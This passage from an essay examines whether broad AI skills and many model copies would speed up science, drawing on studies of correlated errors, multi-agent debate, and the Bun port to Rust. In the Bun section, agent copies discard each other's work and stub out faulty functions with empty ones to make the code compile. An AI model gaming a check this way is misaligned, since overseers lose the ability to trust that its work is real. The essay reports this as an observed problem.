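The same method worked, less reliably, for other hidden facts. A model trained on individual coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could sometimes write down the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers tried both. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, though it wasn't allowed to reason in writing.

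Very different amounts of evidence may explain the apparent contradiction with the two-hop results. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model about 5,000 statements on each hidden city, all of which became easier to predict once it represented the city as something like "Paris", so training reinforced the connection thousands of times. Inferring that fish oil might help with Raynaud's disease barely improves a model's predictions in training if no document mentions the link. Swanson had only 59 articles, and his hypothesis would not have made any of them easier to predict.

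A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), covers a kind of inference closer to scientific explanation, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain what it sees later. In earlier studies, for example, models took in more information from a source that later data supported than from one it contradicted. The paper explains this as the models inferring which source to trust. Such inference would be useful in science, but it is still some way from proposing a new explanation.

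### Daydreaming

Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which are trained on far more text than any person has read, seemed never to have produced a major breakthrough or an unexpected insight. Someone who had memorised a small fraction of the medical literature would surely notice a few links like Swanson's.

The writer Gwern Branwen offered an answer in *AI Daydreaming*, an essay from 2025. He argued that models lack two things that people have. They can't learn from experience after training, and they have no equivalent of the background thinking that gives people ideas in the shower. A model thinks only when it has a prompt. He proposed to give it something to do in between:

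1. A program picks two concepts from memory.
2. One model looks for connections between them that aren't obvious.
3. A second model acts as a critic and rejects those that aren't valuable.
4. The surviving ideas go back into memory, where later rounds can combine them with others.

Branwen accepted that most of this work would be wasted and called the cost a "daydreaming tax". He thought developers might pay it to produce training data that nobody else had. Expensive models would do the daydreaming, and cheaper ones would learn from the results.

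The two-hop experiments suggest that parts of this plan are sound. The loop puts both concepts into the prompt, and models combine facts much better there than when the facts are stored separately in the weights. Training on the results should also help, since the models that Karmim and colleagues studied could combine facts about people who had appeared in combined facts during training. A cheap model trained on a million daydreams might seem to have noticed many things by itself.

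The critic is the weak point because, if it judged 5 billion pairs with 99 percent accuracy, it would let through 10,000 bad ideas for every good one. The last step would put them all into memory as material for further ideas. A second critic would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, which is hard to arrange if both run on the same weights. The loop could also do better by following chains like Swanson's instead of picking pairs at random.

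I also doubt that the lack of background thinking was the whole answer to Patel. A person can ask a model to look for links between two literatures, and it will work on the problem for hours. If that produced valuable discoveries most of the time, people would already have been doing it constantly. More likely, models could already produce plenty of plausible links, but neither the models nor their users could easily check which were true.

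### A problem from 1859

Part of Patel's question now looks out of date. If Claude and Levent Alpoge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it is a major breakthrough. It also avoided both of the difficulties above. Nobody had to search billions of possibilities for a problem worth solving, because Bernhard Riemann had stated this one in 1859 and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it mattered. And because a computer could check the Lean proof, Claude and Alpoge could discard failed attempts without asking a person to read them. People still had to make sure that the Lean statement matched the hypothesis.

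The research questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents had only the first of these advantages, since no program could check whether an agent's paper was any good. The reviewing agent's criticism led only to caveats, so Branwen's loop would probably need both a competent critic and something that makes the other model start again.

| Result | Were fields combined? | Who chose the problem? | Who checked the answer? |
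|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's disease | Yes, two medical literatures | Swanson | Doctors, in a trial of 32 patients |
| Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps, within mathematics | Riemann | A proof-checking program |
| Two papers on AI | No | The authors of the original papers | The same authors |

Of the three, only the oldest is clearly the kind of discovery that Kurzweil's argument requires, and a person made it. The proof shows that a model can contribute to extremely hard work within a field where results are easy to check. But a system trained only on mathematics might have done as well, so the proof doesn't show that knowing medicine, music and transistor design helped.

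A fair test would have to separate the effect of breadth from everything else that makes a model good. Researchers could train a model only on text written up to a certain date, have it propose links between fields, and count how many of them later experiments confirmed. A current model couldn't be tested on the fish oil link because its training data includes accounts of Swanson's work. Researchers would also need to give the same computing power to a group of specialised models that could communicate with one another, and the same questions to a group of human experts. If the single broad model found good links that both groups missed, that would be evidence that expertise works better when combined in one system. The test would be slow in medicine, where confirming one link can mean giving people capsules for months, so mathematics or computer science would be a more practical place to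 start.

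## Do many copies working together outperform one?

Kurzweil's boldest claim about pooling is that a million machines could join to become one and then separate again. Computers already pool processing power this way, since a large model usually runs across many chips. Joining minds is harder, because averaging the weights of a million copies would give one model no bigger than the original. Copies that work together today therefore remain separate agents that send one another text. They can already do this in large groups. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Whether a group does better work than one copy depends largely on how it uses its members.

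Copies can save time by dividing a task among themselves, but this improves the result only if a single copy would run out of time or couldn't fit the whole task into its context.

Copies can also attempt the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success 65 percent of the time, and fifty attempts 99.5 percent. But this requires a way to recognise success, such as a program that checks a formal proof. When a question has a short answer, the copies can vote, which works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If 60 percent of copies tend to give the same wrong answer, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it.

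Copies can also check one another's work. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of mistakes. Two reviewers whose misses are independent let 4 percent through, but two who miss the same mistakes still let 20 percent through.

### Fewer than two judges

Voting and checking work much better if the copies make different mistakes. Copies of a model can give different answers, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random, but they share any errors they learned in training.

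Suppose n copies estimate the cost of a bridge and someone takes the average. If each estimate has variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean) and any two estimates have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding copies shrinks only the second term, because the first comes from errors that the copies share.

| Number of estimates | Variance left if independent | Variance left if r = 0.6 |
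|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.6 between copies, the first ten provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. By the earlier formula for correlated observations, a thousand copies reduce random error less than two independent judges would. Averaging also can't remove a bias. If the typical estimate is 20 percent too low, the average will be too.

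A group of people could beat a group of copies even if each person were less accurate than each copy. Suppose a copy's estimate has a variance of 1 and a person's has a variance of 2, but the correlation is 0.6 between copies and only 0.1 between people. The average of five people's estimates then has a variance of 2 × (0.1 + 0.9/5) = 0.56, while the average of the copies' estimates can't get below 0.6, however many copies there are. The copies could still win if each were much more accurate. With a variance of 0.2, a single copy would do as well as an unlimited number of these people.

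The figure of 0.6 is only an example, since the real correlation depends on the model and the question. But there is good evidence that even different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 agreed on 42 percent of their shared errors, compared with 13 percent by chance.

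These are rates of agreement, so they can't go into the formula as r. They also come from different models, and copies of one model probably agree more. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so this problem may not go away as models improve. Shared errors also make checking harder. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

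### Time is a river

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety, so Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found 37 different comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, but 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

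Their more serious objection is that the original study didn't ask any people. Perhaps most people would also say that time is a river. The study also counted two answers as nearly the same if their similarity score passed a threshold, but 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed it too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one.

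They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A developer who wants a thousand ideas from a thousand copies should therefore give each copy different instructions. This is an easy way to get different metaphors, but it won't supply knowledge that none of the copies has.

### Voting beats debating

Researchers have tried to improve the answers of copies by having them debate. Typically, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The group often does better than one agent answering once, but it also uses much more computing, which may be the real reason for the gain.

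Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies to separate these effects. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, five agents that debated were right 71.5 percent of the time, and a simple vote on five agents' first answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7 percent of the time. Across the nine studies, groups that communicated scored 4.2 points lower on average than non-communicating systems that could also take several samples or had a comparable budget.

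A simple model in the same paper explains how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right, one round of discussion changes that fraction by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

If a wrong agent switches to the right answer after discussion with probability a = 0.2, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability b = 0.1, then discussion helps only when the share of agents who start out right, p, is below a/(a + b), or two-thirds. When half start out right, discussion raises that share by 5 percentage points. When 80 percent do, it lowers the share by 4 points, because more agents have a right answer they can be talked out of.

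*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a more general argument from information theory. An agent writes each message using only its context, so the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does. In principle, then, an agent with the whole context can do at least as well as one that gets only messages about it. This fits Kurzweil's picture quite well, because machines that became one would share everything instead of sending summaries.

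In practice, models don't use long contexts perfectly, and some tasks are too big for any context, so a group can still outperform a single copy. A group also has an advantage when its members start with different information, but only if they communicate it well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

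### Finance and Minecraft

The examples so far mostly involve questions with short answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Kim) tested groups on longer tasks that require tools. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results without a vote. In the other three, a lead agent assigned the work, the agents debated as equals, or the group combined these two methods.

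The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and type of group. Of these, 180 are on the four tests for which the researchers also tracked costs. They tried to give every system the same total budget for reasoning. The scores below are percentages, averaged over models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Test | Single agent | Best group | Best group's change | Worst group's change |
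|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and then crafts the wall. One group of agents split these steps among its members, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the materials. The group used up its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have finished in three turns.

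On average, the groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Communication also grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten. They say that with a fixed budget, each agent in a group of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. Combining different models didn't solve the problem. In a small follow-up on web searches, mixed groups with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower than groups made up only of the stronger model, and mixed groups that debated gained just 2 points.

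Kim, Gu and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of the tasks. Debate would have a similar limit in the simple model above. But the evidence for the exact threshold is fairly weak, because the estimate behind it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six tests.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. One agent talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. This group did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, and its average score was 28 points lower. It did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted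 a gain. When the researchers removed the limit on how much the group could write, it at best matched the single agent in those cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the group had a design fault: the agent that planned the work had never seen the list of tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change the database, it did exactly what the order said only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed group would probably have lost by less.

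The most favourable figures come from Anthropic, which sells such a system. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on the company's own research test. For example, the group found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by giving each helper part of the list, while a single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

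According to Anthropic, groups of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. Much of a group's gain over a single agent may come from using nearly four times as many tokens. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. But if a task is valuable and too big for one context, the user will want to use more tokens, and a group is a practical way to do that.

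### Porting Bun

Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks were less suitable for groups of copies, because few parts of each task could be done in parallel. A year later, a group of copies completed a very large coding project.

Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how copies of Claude translated his program Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs and builds JavaScript software. Sumner wanted it in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

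Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source. But the port clearly exists. Willison (2026) looked inside the released version of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that give out tasks to agents and collect the results. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide. Other copies worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
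2. After a trial on three files, the copies translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections.
3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which a workflow divided among 64 copies.
4. The copies ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures until every test passed.

The project was easy to divide because Bun already existed. The Zig code determined what each Rust file had to do, so the copies rarely had to agree on a design, and the guide covered most of the questions that affected many files. The work was also unusually easy to check. The compiler rejected some kinds of error, and Bun came with about 60,000 tests that made over a million checks. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests worked on both versions. A team inventing a new product has no old version to copy and no complete set of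 tests that defines success.

Even so, the copies interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the main translation, some of them began running commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands and split the copies among four separate folders. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. He fixed this within hours by changing the reviewers' instructions, but a person had to notice the problem first. He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them.

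The reviewers show that copies with the same weights can differ enough in their mistakes to catch some of each other's. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught real bugs, such as one that would have freed the same memory twice. But they and the tests missed 19 known faults. Most involved code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, a difference that every copy could easily miss.

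Together the copies generated 690 million tokens. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would have needed 80 days to write that much, even if it never had to wait for the compiler or the tests. So the group was at least about seven times as fast as one copy, and at most about 64 times, since no more than 64 copies ran at once. It's less clear that the group produced better code. A single copy could have reviewed its own work in a fresh context, and with enough time it might have done just as well.

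### A patchwork of specialists

The members of a group don't all have to be copies of one model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but aren't generally intelligent individually. Companies and markets already combine people in this way. Market prices, for example, bring together information that no single trader has. Tomašev and colleagues add that narrow specialists may be cheaper than a general model for some of the work, which would give developers a reason to build such a system.

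A patchwork of specialists has coverage only if each question reaches the right one, as happened in the earlier example of the chemist, the statistician and the physician. If a tenth of the questions went to specialists in the wrong field, who averaged about 37, the group's average would fall from 95 to 89, which is still far better than any one specialist's. But the group would lose more on a problem like the drug trial, which needs all three fields at once.

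A group can't use a skill that none of its members has, so combining today's models won't make them good at continual learning. General models may also overtake specialists, as they did on medical questions. The hypothesis is most plausible for work that can be divided cleanly among agents.

### Firms of copies

In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, Dwarkesh Patel described how a firm staffed by AI could copy its best worker, or a whole team, as often as it could pay for the computing. A human company can't clone its best engineer, and a team that works well in one office is hard to recreate in another. In an AI firm, copies of the same chief executive could run every department. Running enough copies is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building such a firm.

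Organising the copies would be harder. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares groups of agents to firms, which at first become more efficient as they grow and later become less so. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern on a small scale when groups of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and the most efficient group size could be larger if the agents were better organised.

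Kurzweil's million machines would need a great deal of organisation. If every machine had to talk to every other, about 500 billion pairs would have to communicate. A hierarchy avoids this, but with ten machines reporting to each manager, a million workers would need 111,111 managers in six levels. If each level passed on 90 percent of the important information it received, only 53 percent would reach the top. Copies of the chief executive would have the same judgement in every department, but each would know only about its own department until the others reported to it.

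A firm of copies would also be bad at noticing its own mistakes, because its managers would share the workers' weaknesses. Human firms partly avoid this by hiring people with different backgrounds and paying outside auditors. They also compete with firms that have made different bets, so when one is wrong about what customers want, another may be right. If thousands of firms ran on copies of the same model, they might all make the same bet. Using models from several companies would help only somewhat, because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

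## What holds back a machine that has all the skills?

Suppose developers solve every problem described so far. Their machine has peak skill in every field and uses those skills together, and its copies cost little and work well as a group. Its results would still depend on how fast cells grow, what people are willing to tell it and how long a regulator takes to reply.

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier for processors working in parallel, applies to any project with fast and slow parts. If a machine does a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

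speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work done 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

If a machine can speed up 90 percent of the work, making it a million times faster than people instead of a thousand times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.9 to 10. Beyond a certain point, the work that the machine can't speed up matters far more than the machine's speed.

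### A drug and a proof

Suppose a drug project lasts ten years (the figures are invented). People spend three of those years thinking: they choose a target in the body, design a compound, plan the trials and analyse the results. They spend the other seven growing cells, testing the compound in animals and treating patients. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster reduces the three years to about a day. The project then takes seven years and a day, so it runs only 1.4 times as fast.

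Speeding up paperwork also saves little time overall when the paperwork is a small part of a project. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a program called AutoIND cut the time needed to draft applications for human drug trials by about 97 percent, making drafting about 33 times as fast. If drafting took up 2 percent of a drug project's time, the drug would arrive only about 2 percent sooner.

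A proof that a computer can check involves almost no waiting. Suppose people do only 0.1 percent of the work, mainly confirming that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. If a machine does the rest a thousand times faster than people would, the whole project goes about 500 times faster. Proofs are both easier to check and quicker to test than medical treatments, so there are two reasons to expect machines to transform mathematics before medicine.

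But Amdahl's law treats the amount of slow work as fixed, and a clever machine could reduce it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a company needs about ten attempts for each success. If the machine chose compounds so well that half of them succeeded, the company would need only about two attempts, although each trial would take just as long.

Better drugs also need smaller trials. In a standard comparison of two groups, the number of patients in each is roughly

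n = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, but one with twice the effect needs only 100. Even so, finding out directly whether a drug is safe after five years takes five years.

### What nobody wrote down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy runs largely on knowledge of particular times and places, which no central planner could collect. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living from boats that would otherwise sail half-empty. A machine could have all the skills of the best shipper and still not know which boat has room next week. It would have to ask someone, and if that person was willing to answer, it would learn the answer at the speed of human speech.

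Old computer code may pose a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose oldest code dates from 2012. After developers adopted AI tools, their monthly output rose about 44 percent in collections of code created since 2022. In older collections it rose about 12 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps only the people who wrote the old code remember the reasons for many of its odd features. But the newer code also uses more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

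### Seventeen times the code

In June 2025, the same company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. He and his colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed.

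Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI, and two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

Human review didn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented less often. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note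 that this measure would miss slower damage.

A company can therefore relieve a human bottleneck by having people review less of the work. Whether this is wise depends on how good the automatic reviewers are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83.0 percent of the parts of papers that human panels criticised, but made only 46.3 percent of the human panels' specific criticisms. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. The study recommends adding AI reviewers to human panels instead of replacing people with them, partly because AI reviewers repeat one another far more than people do.

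People may soon have no choice but to let machines review research papers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that machines will eventually both write and review papers. But where the law requires a person's approval, as for a new medicine, legislators would have to change the law before machines could take over.

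Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best evidence on how much extra work reaches users in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers in a current comparison group would have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

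| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain in commits, 180 percent, shrinks to 30 percent for releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI produces. How much the human steps matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For two equally important inputs that both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 means that

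output = ((AI work^−3 + human work^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

If the AI work doubles while the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. However much the AI work grows, output never rises by more than 26 percent. Amdahl's law is the same formula with exponents of −1, and it would allow output to double. Software development therefore seems even harder to speed up than it would be under Amdahl's law, perhaps because some of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write.

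The team also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

### The cost of a good idea

Copies are cheap compared with people, but spending on them is growing quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. The monthly spending is still a small fraction of an engineer's salary. In an OpenAI chart discussed by Willison, the median OpenAI researcher's AI spending rose from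 almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, or about $150,000 per working year.

Failed ideas account for much of the cost of research. The Decoder reports that METR studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. The contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that was already highly optimised. AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

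More copies also produce more ideas to test, and in AI research the tests require computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. A lab with a million brilliant copies but no spare processors would have many ideas waiting to be tested.

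Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would make AI research accelerate by itself, without more people or more computers. Their answer depends on three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of ability) × (gain in ability from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the gain in ability from better algorithms at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Research would therefore accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

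The real figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so the true average is probably below 9 percent. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so it may now be higher than the average.

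Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own research pace as of September 2026, which fits this fairly well. By Amdahl's law, making some tasks four times as fast would less than double the overall pace if those tasks made up less than two-thirds of the work.

None of this rules out a rapid acceleration later. Two of the paper's authors write in a note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming. The acceleration might also be narrow, if AI became much better at improving algorithms but not at work whose results are harder to check.

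### Next month's weather

A more intelligent weather forecaster could correct faults in the model but couldn't recover measurements that nobody took. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every two days and a forecast becomes useless when the error has grown 32-fold, which takes ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would allow about ten more doublings, or 20 more days, and instruments a million times as accurate would allow about 40 more days. Better instruments would help less with real weather, because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists often put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

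The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about politics in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They may be right about events that depend on millions of private decisions, though it is hard to know in advance how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

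A machine doesn't always need to see far ahead, however. A sailor who can't predict every gust can still reach the harbour by correcting course as the wind changes. A machine that detects changes sooner and responds faster may manage a power grid or an epidemic much better than people do, even if its long-range forecasts are no better than theirs.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that science slows down as it goes deeper. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that understanding a natural system more deeply usually requires increasingly specialised knowledge and increasingly complex theories. They thought this would slow research on the brain especially, because evolution has shaped each of the brain's structures for a particular purpose.

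Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. One of those arguments, which he had used against Lanier, is that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to another critic, he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

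This is a good answer to the claim that every part of the brain needs its own explanation, but a weaker one to the claim that understanding gets harder, because the consequences of a short description can take a long time to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but after centuries of study people still haven't worked out everything that follows from them.

The brake works partly through the burden of knowledge that Jones described, which Kurzweil does not mention. A machine with peak skill in every field would largely escape that burden. It would still need new observations, so the brake should slow the machine too, though less than it slows people.

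In a passage that Gwern quotes, the writer Ramez Naam applies a similar idea to designing minds. He supposes that the difficulty grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

The example seems to contain a mistake. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and built an AI of 2, it has solved a problem of difficulty 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should manage a difficulty of 8, so it could build an AI of about 2.8, not 1.4. The next would reach about 3.4, and later versions would approach 4 without passing it. On these assumptions there would be no intelligence explosion, but the last machines would be nearly four times as intelligent as the original team.

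### Squirrels and octopuses

A machine that at least equals a person at every human skill, and is better at most of them, comes out ahead however many dimensions intelligence has. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine simply "smarter than humans". A squirrel, for instance, can remember the locations of thousands of acorns. Kelly is right that nobody can put squirrels, calculators and people in a single order, but comparing this machine with a person doesn't require one.

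Kelly's other main objection, which is more serious, is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a powerful enough mind could solve problems such as disease just by thinking about them. For example, people know too little about how cells age, and learning more requires experiments. The drug project above faces the same limit, and Kelly doesn't estimate how large it is.

François Chollet, who later designed the first ARC test, argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings. He asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions. He observed that science seems to advance at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

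The point about science supports Allen and Greaves, since steady progress from ever more researchers means each one contributes less. But the importance of civilisation partly favours the machine, because language models learn from civilisation's writing and can use many of its tools. Surroundings don't explain everything either, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read a novel.

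### Forty years or five

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be important. They compare it to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because it takes time to invent a method, turn it into useful products and get organisations to adopt them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until decades later, when they redesigned their factories around the new source of power. In work such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further.

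This argument is strongest for existing organisations, which have habits and staff to change. Even so, within months, automated reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were checking more pull requests than people were. A new firm built around AI would have no old factory to redesign, but a new hospital would still need licences, buildings and patients who trust it.

Dario Amodei takes a middle position in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks how much the extra intelligence would help when other things limit progress. These limits include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks they would hold the machines back severely at first, but that over time the machines would find ways around many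 of them, for example by designing experiments that produce clearer results, though not around the laws of physics.

Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold speed-up requires the slow part of the work to shrink to a tenth of the original total time, however fast the machines think.

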